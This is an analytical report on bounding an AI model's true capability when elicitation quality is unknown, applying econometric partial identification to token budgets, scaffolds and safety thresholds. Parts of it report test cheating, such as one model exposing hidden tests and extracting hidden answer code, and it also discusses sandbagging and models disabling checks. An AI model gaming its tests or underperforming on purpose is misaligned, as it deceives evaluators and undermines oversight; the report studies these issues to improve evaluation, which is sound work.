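# Partial identification bounds on an AI model's true capability when the quality of elicitation is unknown

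## What a capability test measures, and the quantity to be bounded

A capability test gives an AI model a set of tasks and counts how many it solves. Developers and governments use such tests to judge whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network without human help, and therefore needs stronger safeguards before release. The count depends on the model, but also on how the testers prompted it, which tools they gave it and how long they let it work. A safety decision depends instead on how much somebody else could get the same model to do with more money, more time or better ideas.

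Partial identification is a set of methods from econometrics for questions that data can answer only in part. The economist Charles Manski developed it from the late 1980s onward. The analyst reports the whole range of values that fit both the data and the stated assumptions, rather than a single best estimate. For a capability test, the analyst reports a lower and an upper limit on what the model can do, and the assumptions behind each.

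### A test, a budget and a threshold

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a large language model (LLM) on 200 computer security tasks. Each task has a definite answer, such as a secret string on a server that the model must break into, so a program can mark every attempt right or wrong. The measured pass rate is the share of tasks that the model solves.

A language model only produces text. To let it act, the evaluator runs it inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, feeds back the results, keeps notes and repeats the cycle until the model solves the task or the budget runs out. The budget is a number of tokens, the short pieces of text (often words or parts of words) that a model reads and writes. In the example, the evaluator allows 10 million tokens per task and records how many the model had used at each success. The model has solved 20 tasks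 (10%) after 2.5 million tokens, 30 (15%) after 5 million and 40 (20%) after 10 million. A graph of these cumulative pass rates against the budget is a capability curve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call it a cumulative success curve in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of such tasks. The people it worries about, such as a criminal group, can spend 100 million tokens per task, ten times what the evaluator spent. To declare the model safe under this rule, the developer needs a below-threshold verdict, meaning a conclusion that even this group could not get the model to 50%. The model has solved 40 tasks and the threshold is 100, so the verdict is a claim that no method available to the group would raise the total by 60 or more.

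Real tests have produced curves of this shape. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular ran its own with up to 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only once the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, which a criminal group could easily afford. In March 2026, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported results for seven models on simulated attacks on whole networks. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the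 budget, with no plateau observed.

An evaluator can vary more than tokens. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and the techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. Another technique is fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task. Evaluators do not always push these techniques to the limit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States and the European Union, states that elicitation need not aim at the upper bound of a model's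 capabilities, only at the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure. A carefully run test may therefore be designed to stop well short of what the model could do.

### What successes prove and what failures leave open

A model that breaks into a server during a test is able to do so, even if it later fails under a worse prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat test successes as a lower bound on capability. This inference requires valid scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that look up benchmark answers online, find solution files left in the test environment or disable checks they would have failed. It also warns against tuning prompts on the same tasks that supply the final score. Once the evaluator has ruled out such faults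 and repeated the runs often enough to average out luck, the pass rate is a lower bound on capability.

A model can fail a task for many reasons besides lack of ability. It may have run out of tokens, refused the task, misread the instructions or lost track of its earlier work. McFadyen and colleagues compare a test with a tight budget to an examination of a human expert under severe time pressure. They also point out that a flat stretch of the capability curve is ambiguous, because a cap on the number of turns or a timeout can flatten the curve regardless of the model's limits.

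The best-known example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Barnett and Thiergart recount that on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, it first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Google's Project Naptime then built a new scaffold around the same model, and the rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A reader could not have inferred from the original 5% that 71% was possible. Scaffolds still matter for newer models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which one fixed model scored from 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold.

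Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on an AI model's capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited the model's best performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar result from a formal model, but finds that an upper bound is possible if the AI model cooperates and does not underperform on purpose.

Failures still carry some information. If a strong team spends months on a model and gets nowhere, most people will reasonably think the model less capable than they did before. But that inference assumes the team would have found a good method if one existed. Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could in principle assess the danger of misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. That proviso is an assumption about elicitation, which may be a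 good one but cannot be inferred from the pass rate.

### True capability at a given effort

To bound "what the model could do", one has to define it. Let a method be a complete recipe for using the model: the prompts, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and any fine-tuning. Each method m has a cost in effort and an expected pass rate p(m). The true capability at effort e is then

C(e) = the highest p(m) that any method m with cost(m) ≤ e could reach.

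The pass rate in this definition is an expected value, averaged over repeated runs and over tasks of the same kind, so a single lucky run does not count. The method must also be chosen without seeing the test tasks. Otherwise the easiest method would be to paste the 200 answers into the prompt, and C(e) would equal 100% for every model that can copy text.

Write e₀ for the evaluator's effort, 10 million tokens in the example, and e₁ for the criminal group's 100 million. Write p₀ for the measured pass rate, 20%. The elicitation gap is the distance between what the evaluator saw and what the group could get, and it has two parts:

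C(e₁) − p₀ = [C(e₀) − p₀] + [C(e₁) − C(e₀)].

The first bracket is the search shortfall, which is how far the evaluator's chosen method fell below the best one available within the same token budget. The second is the effort gain, the further rise from the larger budget. Neither can be negative, because every method that uses at most 10 million tokens also uses at most 100 million. Suppose the best method available would solve 30% of the tasks within 10 million tokens, and the best within 100 million would solve 45%. The search shortfall is then 10 percentage points, the effort gain is 15, and the model is below the threshold. If the shortfall were 20 points and the effort gain were the same, the model would be above the threshold, but the evaluator would have the same data.

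The notation and the split are new to this report, which separates the two parts because they require different evidence. The evaluator could rerun the test at 100 million tokens to measure how its own scaffold performs with a larger budget. This would not show what a better scaffold could have done at either budget, so an evaluator that uses as many tokens as the group may still have a large search shortfall.

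In practice, effort includes staff time, tools and computing power for training as well as tokens, and a realistic limit would list all of these resources. The example counts only tokens per task to keep the arithmetic simple. The appropriate limit depends on who might misuse the model. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) must use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors. For attacks on a developer's own systems, the code itself, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes an outside group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several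 months and up to one million euros on the operation. A limit for elicitation could take the same form.

### Why the effort limit cannot be left out

Without the limit on effort, somebody could fine-tune the model on millions of worked solutions, or train it almost from scratch. The pass rate would then depend largely on the training data and very little on the model that the developer proposes to release. One could try to avoid this by counting only methods that elicit skills the model already has, and excluding those that teach it new ones, but the two kinds of method are hard to tell apart.

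Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking what a model can practically produce under finite budgets. Asking only whether it could produce the right answer rules out almost nothing, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to a vast range of texts. Some behaviours come up in ordinary use, others are rare but appear if one draws enough samples, and still others require a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Which group a behaviour falls into depends partly on the computing budget, so this criterion still includes an effort limit. For example, an answer that turns up once in a thousand samples is out of reach for a person who can draw ten but easily within reach for one who can draw ten thousand.

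Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look for the line in the course of training. They observe that a model with a hidden skill and a model without the skill can score the same before fine-tuning, so the test score cannot separate them. Their measure, Excess Description Length (EDL), works as follows. Take the training examples in order and record how badly the model predicts each answer before it trains on that example. Add up these losses. Then subtract the loss that the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples:

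EDL = (sum of first-sight losses over n examples) − n × (final loss per fresh example).

If the losses on 1,000 training examples sum to 900 bits, and the finished model's average loss on fresh examples is 0.3 bits, the EDL is 900 − 1,000 × 0.3 = 600 bits. This estimates how much usable information the model gained from the examples during training. When the answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps on fresh examples, and the EDL is close to zero.

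Eliciting a skill should take far fewer bits than teaching one, because the examples only need to indicate which existing skills the model should use. Each further example should also add less than the last. In teaching, the amount the model absorbs per example may rise for a while as it combines the components of the new skill. Donoway and colleagues report that experiments on several families of small open models fit this pattern. In one experiment, after they taught a model a skill such as multiplication, the later task behaved like elicitation and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

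The measure has limits that matter for a safety test. Its value changes with the training algorithm, it covers only supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), not reinforcement learning, and a model that is only learning the answer format can distort it. It also measures a difference in the amount of information, with no natural cutoff between eliciting a capability and teaching it.

The distinction between eliciting a skill and teaching it matters less for a threshold decision than it first seems. If the criminal group can teach the model a skill within its budget, the harm to victims is the same whether the skill was latent or new. C(e) therefore includes any fine-tuning that fits within e and excludes any that does not. The distinction does give a reason to expect that some gaps can be closed with few resources. Donoway and colleagues note that actors with few resources may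 be able to elicit a latent skill, but face a higher barrier when they must teach one.

### What people could extract and what the model might do unprompted

The danger discussed so far comes from people who use the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by Joshua Clymer, also considers the danger that something the model encounters in deployment will bring out dangerous behaviour that did not appear in the test. The essay uses "human-bounding elicitation" for attempts to find an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model, and "generalization-bounding elicitation" for attempts to find an upper limit on what the model might do if deployment brings out such behaviour.

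Human-bounding elicitation depends on comparing the evaluator's labour and skills with the adversary's. If the evaluator's red team, the staff who play the attacker, consists of 100 full-time contractors, it probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, and its members are probably more skilled. The comparison fails when the adversary can draw on the whole machine-learning research community, because no red team can substitute for that community. Scaffolds and training methods improve after the test, and a published method is easier to copy than it was to invent. C(e) can therefore rise while the model stays the same, so an estimate of C(e) needs a date. The essay proposes assessing a model under fixed conditions and repeating the assessment as methods advance.

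Evaluators cannot make this comparison for behaviour that the model produces unprompted, because there is no human team to measure themselves against. A model might use abilities that no evaluator knows how to draw out. This is Barnett and Thiergart's main reason for thinking that tests work better for misuse than for autonomous systems. Such hidden ability is part of the search shortfall in the two-part gap, because some input at modest cost would have revealed it and the evaluator did not find that input. Sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms, has the same effect. Human-bounding elicitation suits the running example of the criminal group, although sandbagging would undermine the test there too.

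### From a point to a set

The developer in the example wants to know C(e₁), the model's true capability at 100 million tokens, but has a curve that stops at 10 million under one scaffold. More tests of the same kind will not determine C(e₁). Econometricians call this an identification problem, and a staff survey shows how they handle it. Suppose that a tenth of a large workforce never replies and that half of those who do reply answer yes. Those yes-answers come from 45% of the workforce. The true share is therefore between 45%, if none of the non-repliers would answer yes, and 55%, if all of them would.

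That range is the identified set, meaning all the values of the unknown quantity that fit both the data and the assumptions. Its ends are sharp bounds, because nobody can narrow the range without new data or a new assumption. A range of 40% to 60% would also contain the truth, but it is wider than the data and assumptions require. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a range an outer region. An outer region is often easier to derive and sometimes good enough for the decision at hand. An analyst who assumes that the silent tenth think like everyone else can replace the range with a point estimate of 50%, but the added precision comes entirely from that assumption.

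Sampling error is a separate problem. If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a larger family of similar tasks, the measured 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. With 20,000 tasks, the margin would shrink to about half a point. The evaluator would then know precisely how often the model succeeds with this scaffold at 10 million tokens, but would know no more than before about better scaffolds or larger budgets. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defines an identification problem as one that remains even with unlimited observations of the same kind. The usual error bars around a benchmark score describe only sampling error, so a narrow bar can give false comfort about the elicitation gap.

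Assumptions can narrow the set, but the more an analyst assumes, the less reason others have to believe the conclusion. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He also describes a common way to avoid this tradeoff, which is to replace the question of interest with one that the data can answer exactly. A developer does this when it reports the pass rate under its own protocol and lets readers take that figure for the model's limit. Molinari recommends a procedure that keeps the original question. The analyst first works out what the data imply on their own, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one shrinks the set.

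Economists have begun to apply partial identification to language models, though to bound a quantity other than capability. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study models that sort items into two classes when nobody observes the true class, and ask what share of the items belongs to a given class. Without restrictions that separate the two classes, the models' answers are consistent with any share from 0 to 100%. Several weak assumptions that sound plausible leave the range just as wide. Outside calibration, meaning evidence from elsewhere about how the models' answers relate to the truth, does narrow it. No published work appears to carry out the corresponding analysis for capability tests when the quality of elicitation is unknown.

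In the running example, a developer could assume that its evaluator found the best method at 10 million tokens and that another 90 million would add nothing. Both parts of the gap would then be zero, true capability would be exactly 20%, and the model would be below the threshold. AISI's cyber results give good reason to doubt the assumption about tokens, and the GPT-4 Turbo case gives good reason to doubt the one about methods. A developer who assumes nothing about elicitation keeps full credibility but cannot put the upper bound below 100%. A credible below-threshold verdict needs assumptions between these extremes that are strong enough to bring the upper bound under 50% and that the available evidence can support.

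## Bounds that assume nothing about elicitation

A developer can use its test results to bound a model's true capability without assuming anything about elicitation, by allowing for every unobserved outcome to have been either a success or a failure. Econometricians call these limits worst-case bounds. In the running example, the bounds on true capability are 20% and 100%.

### Known successes plus unknown outcomes

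The range for the staff survey, in which a tenth of the workforce never replied, comes from a method that Manski introduced in 1989 and Molinari sets out in general form. The same arithmetic applies to a capability test with unclear results. Let s be the share of tasks that the model clearly solved, u the share whose outcome nobody can settle, and r the fraction of those unsettled tasks that the model really solved. The pass rate is then

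p = s + r × u.

The data contain no information about r, but it cannot be below 0 or above 1. It follows that

s ≤ p ≤ s + u.

This range has width u, the unknown share. The bounds are sharp because every value between them corresponds to some possible r.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example rechecks the 160 tasks it marked as failures and confirms 140 of them. In the other 20, the model submitted the right secret string but may have copied it from a file the testers left in the test environment. The evaluator now has 20% clear passes, 70% clear failures and 10% disputed runs, so the pass rate under its own method is between 20% and 30%.

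It is common to drop the disputed runs and report 40 successes out of 180, or 22.2%. That figure is right only if the model also solved 22.2% of the 20 disputed tasks, or between four and five of them. Statisticians call this the assumption that data are missing at random. Molinari notes that it is non-refutable, meaning that no observed data could contradict it. There may still be good reasons to doubt it. If the model takes shortcuts mainly when a task is too hard for it, the disputed tasks are harder than average and the true figure is closer to 20%. If it takes any shortcut it finds, even on tasks it could have solved properly, the figure could be closer to 30%.

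### A model that cheated on its test

In June 2026, disputed runs prevented an outside evaluator from measuring a leading model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported detecting cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same scaffold (METR, 2026). It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Such a run shows that the model found a way around the task, but not whether it could have solved the task as intended.

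METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The AI model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One can write it as

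probability of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of 2 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and an AI model usually needs much less time than the human expert. It also applies only to METR's mix of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current set.

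For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The last figure is more than twenty times as large and lies far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, because that interval covers only sampling error and counts every cheating run as a failure. Dropping the cheating runs did not produce a sensible compromise either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a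 capable model. The resulting interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3 and 270 hours are not quite worst-case bounds, because some mixture of successes and failures could give a figure outside that range. The curve has two parameters, so changing a failure on a short task into a success can make the curve steeper and lower the estimated horizon. A time horizon also has no logical maximum, unlike a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%, so if the model solved every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon.

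METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. This is a sensible way to judge a model when the main test has failed, but the upper limit then comes from the assumption that the model is close to the trend. Because the trend consists of measured results, a model exactly on it could still have a large elicitation gap if evaluators had also fallen well short of what earlier models could do. METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a longer below-threshold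 argument.

A smaller share of disputed runs would have helped, but more runs of the same kind would not have settled the matter. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have reduced the number of disputed runs. Five months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

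### Answers that a safeguard blocks

An outcome can also be missing because a filter stopped the question from reaching the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic made available only to selected partners. Automatic classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, the user gets a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester doesn't learn how Fable 5 would have answered.

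Testers can calculate the bounds if they know which answers are missing. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent benchmarking company Vals AI, gives the necessary figures for that model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Older models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks. The score was 85.02% with those answers included and 79.03% with all 23 counted as failures. The lower score means that Fable 5.1 solved 211 tasks without help. On its own, it could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 23 tasks where it had help, so its pass rate would be between 79.0% and 87.6%. Dropping those tasks would give 86.5%, close to the top of that range.

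The missing share can be much larger. Vals AI also tested the original Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a combined score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions, and Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. In the worst case, the lower bound on Fable 5's own score is 55.56% and the upper bound is at least 93.18%.

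Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that made even this calculation impossible. It applied to requests for help with building advanced language models. According to Anthropic's original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small set of specially trained weights. A day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers had accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, describes the replacement. Users of Anthropic's apps receive a notice saying which model answered, and developers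 who send requests from their own software receive a refusal with a stated reason.

Under the original policy, an outside tester would not have known u, the share of missing outcomes, because any poor answer about building language models might have been deliberately weakened. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of all traffic, but on a test made up entirely of tasks about building language models, the affected share could have been close to 100%. Without a reliable limit on that share, the tester would have had to treat every failure as an unknown outcome, and the upper bound would have been 100%.

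Whether a blocked answer counts as a failure or as missing data depends on whose use of the model is being evaluated. For someone who has only the public version and cannot get past the filter, it is a failure. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter, so a blocked answer leaves the outcome for that person unknown.

### Why the upper bound stays at 100%

Poor elicitation creates the same difficulty as a hidden safeguard. The evaluator records a failure and cannot tell whether a better prompt, scaffold or budget would have produced a success. In the running example, this applies to all 160 failed tasks. With s = 20% and u = 80%, the formula gives a lower bound of 20% and an upper bound of 100%.

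The bounds are wide because nobody has tried the better method on even one task. Lee and Weidner (2026), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, write Manski's bounds for medical and economic studies in a form that shows why. The researcher uses the observed outcome for each person who received the treatment. For everyone else, the researcher fills in the lowest possible value to get the lower bound and the highest possible value to get the upper bound. The bounds get closer together as more people receive the treatment. For a method that the evaluator has never run, every task counts as untreated, so the bounds on that method's pass rate are 0% and 100%. The lower bound on true capability is above zero only because C(e₁) is the best result of any affordable method, and the evaluator's own method, which is one of these, already reached 20%.

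It remains to show that the data exclude nothing between 20% and 100%. Choose any value c from p₀ to 1. Suppose that some untried method within the criminal group's budget solves everything that the evaluator's method solves, plus a fraction

λ = (c − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

of the rest. Its pass rate is p₀ + λ(1 − p₀), which equals c. For c = 60%, λ is one half, and the method solves the original 40 tasks and 80 of the 160 failures, or 120 out of 200. If no other affordable method does better, true capability is exactly c. The evaluator never ran this method, so its results would have been the same for every choice of c. The identified set is therefore the whole range from 20% to 100%.

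A model can be judged below a threshold only if every value in the identified set is below it. The set always includes 100%, so whatever the threshold, test results alone can never show that a model is below it and does not need stronger safeguards. They can show that a model is above the threshold and needs stronger safeguards, even with no assumption about elicitation. For example, if the model had solved 120 tasks, the set would run from 60% to 100%, which is entirely above the developer's 50% threshold.

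A larger test reduces only the sampling error. If the model solved 20% of 20,000 tasks instead of 20% of 200, a one-sided 95% lower limit would rise from about 15% to 19.5%, but the upper bound would remain at 100%. Trying more methods can also raise only the lower bound. If a second scaffold solved 50 of the 200 tasks, the range would become 25% to 100%, because other methods would remain untried.

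Chen and colleagues use a closely related argument to reach a range of 0 to 100% for the share of items that belong to a class. Suppose that language models label comments as toxic or harmless, but produce the same mix of labels for the truly toxic comments as for the rest. Any set of labels could have arisen this way, whatever the true share of toxic comments.

They also show that, under these conditions, a method that always reports an interval and captures the true share 95% of the time must report the full range, 0 to 100%, in at least 90% of samples. Similar reasoning applies to capability tests. Suppose a procedure calculates an upper limit on C(e₁) from the test results and is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true capability. When the true capability is 100%, the procedure is right only if it reports 100%, so it must do so at least 95% of the time. The results look the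 same when the true capability is 20%, so it must report 100% at least 95% of the time in that case too. A better statistical method can't avoid this without an assumption that rules out some of the possible values.

In the labelling problem, the additional information comes from checking the models against known cases. If the models label 30% of comments as toxic, and the check shows that they catch at least 75% of toxic comments, then at most 0.30/0.75, or 40%, of the comments are toxic. A capability evaluator would need a comparable figure for how much of a model's true capability their elicitation methods usually bring out, and they can't get it from the model's own pass rate.

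### What the lower bound takes for granted

Even the 20% lower bound depends on conditions that the evaluator has to check, including that the successes are genuine. If the model had found 10 of its 40 secret strings in leftover files, the lower bound would fall to 15%.

The people the developer worries about must also be able to use the method that produced the successes. Evaluators often have better access than the public. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and several of its other biological and chemical weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. Results from such versions give a lower bound for an attacker who steals the weights and removes the safeguards, if this fits within the attacker's budget.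 They do not give one for an attacker who has only the public version and cannot get past its safeguards, so for that attacker the evaluator would have to count only successes obtained under the same restrictions.

The model the evaluator tested may also differ from the one the developer releases. Anthropic's helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training than the final Mythos 5. The company did not compare the two directly, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. If the final model were weaker in some of these capabilities, a lower bound from the earlier version could be too high.

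## Assuming that more effort never lowers capability

An evaluator has to add assumptions to narrow the worst-case range of 20% to 100%. One of the easiest to accept is that giving a person more tokens, more time or better tools never reduces what they can get out of a model. Economists call this assumption monotone response. In the running example, it doesn't lower the upper bound, because the criminal group puts in more effort than the evaluator did.

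### What monotone response adds to the data

Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, studied populations in which each member receives one of several treatments and the researcher sees only the outcome of that treatment. Schooling is a typical case. A survey may record the wage of somebody who left school after 12 years, but nobody observes what the same person would have earned after 10 years or 16. When the treatments run in order from less to more, monotone response is the assumption that, for every member j of the population,

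t₂ ≥ t₁ implies yⱼ(t₂) ≥ yⱼ(t₁),

where yⱼ(t) is the outcome that j would have under treatment t. For schooling, this means that an extra year never lowers anybody's wage. The gain may be zero or enormous, and it may differ from person to person. Manski also assumes nothing about why people received the treatments they did.

In a capability test, the tasks correspond to the people and the token budgets to the treatments. Suppose the evaluator keeps its scaffold fixed and varies only the budget. Under monotone response, a task that the model solved with 10 million tokens would also be solved with 100 million. A task that it failed with 10 million would also be failed with 5 million, but might be solved with 100 million. The criminal group has a larger budget than the evaluator, so the model would solve the same 40 tasks for the group, and might or might not solve each of the 160 that it failed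 in the evaluator's test.

Averaging over the tasks gives Manski's bounds, which Jiang, Chiba and VanderWeele (2014), in *Monotone Confounding, Monotone Treatment Selection and Monotone Treatment Response*, restate in general form. For a pass rate, which must lie between 0 and 100%, they are

lower bound at budget t = (share of tasks tested at t or less) × (their pass rate),

upper bound at budget t = (share tested at t or more) × (their pass rate) + (share tested at less than t) × 100%.

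The evaluator tested every task at 10 million tokens, and the model passed 20% of them. Under monotone response, the pass rate is therefore between 20% and 100% at the group's budget of 100 million tokens, and between 0% and 20% at 5 million. Without the assumption, the bounds at any untested budget would be 0% and 100%, so the assumption raises the lower bound at the group's budget but doesn't change the upper bound. The bounds would be the same if the group could use only 11 million tokens, because the assumption doesn't limit how steeply the pass rate can rise.

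To lower the upper bound, the evaluator has to run some tasks at the group's budget or above. Suppose it runs only half of the tasks at 100 million tokens. The model solves 35 of those 100 tasks, and 20 of the other 100 at 10 million tokens. The lower bound at 100 million tokens is 27.5%, and the upper bound is half of 35% plus half of 100%, or 67.5%. The range is wide because the evaluator might have run the easiest tasks at the smaller budget.

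*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) describes a further assumption that deals with this possibility, called monotone treatment selection. It states that the members who received more treatment would have done at least as well on average as the others at any given treatment level. This would hold if the evaluator had given the larger budget to the tasks that looked easiest for the model. The remaining 100 tasks would then have reached at most 35% at 100 million tokens, and the range would shrink to between 27.5% and 35%. If the evaluator had instead chosen the tasks for the larger budget at random, 35% would be an ordinary estimate for the whole set, subject only to sampling error.

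These narrower ranges apply to one scaffold. Other scaffolds remain untried, so the upper bound on C(e₁) would still be 100%.

### Longer runs can make a fixed method worse

Monotone response can also be false for a single scaffold or prompt. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they think for longer. In the simplest tasks, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two, but one to five distractions, such as statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code, come before the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When it was asked to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractions and to about 80% with the code. In their written reasoning,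 models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

In a second experiment, the researchers let the models choose how long to reason, drew five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. R1's accuracy did not show the same decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget. OpenAI's o3 improved with a larger budget on the version with code, so the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task.

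Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the problem, and on standard arithmetic benchmarks accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Their results show that an evaluator can't simply assume monotone response with a fixed method, but they don't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy on security tasks.

A user with a large budget could avoid the decline on the fruit questions by turning the reasoning off. On another task, predicting grades from data with misleading features, a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected the problem. In both cases a better method was available at the same budget.

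True capability, C(e), cannot fall as effort rises, because a higher limit on effort only adds methods to choose from, and the extra resources can go unused (economists call this free disposal). Monotone response is therefore true of C(e) by definition, which is also why the worst-case lower bound was already 20%.

An evaluator who runs a fixed scaffold only at the largest budget may miss some of what the model can do. Suppose the scaffold solves 40% of tasks with 50 million tokens but only 35% with 200 million, because its notes fill up with failed approaches. The evaluator should try several budgets and choose the best one on a separate set of tasks, so that luck does not inflate the final score.

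### Curves that cannot fall

Published capability curves often hide such declines because of how evaluators score them. McFadyen and colleagues, at AISI, count a run as a success from its first correct answer onward, whatever the model does afterwards. If κᵢ is the number of tokens that run i has used when it first gives a correct answer, the curve for tasks with a right-or-wrong score is

S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / (number of all runs).

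This fraction can't fall as t grows, so a rising curve is not evidence that longer runs never do harm. The curve in the running example can't fall either, because the evaluator recorded how many tokens the model had used at each success.

The AISI team also checked how much the rule mattered. The team let a model submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one version of the test, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and on right-or-wrong tasks the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other version, the model learned only that its answer had been saved, so it could replace a right answer with a wrong one. When the team rescored these runs by the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians. Models there often reached a correct answer and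 then changed it. Solve rates did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

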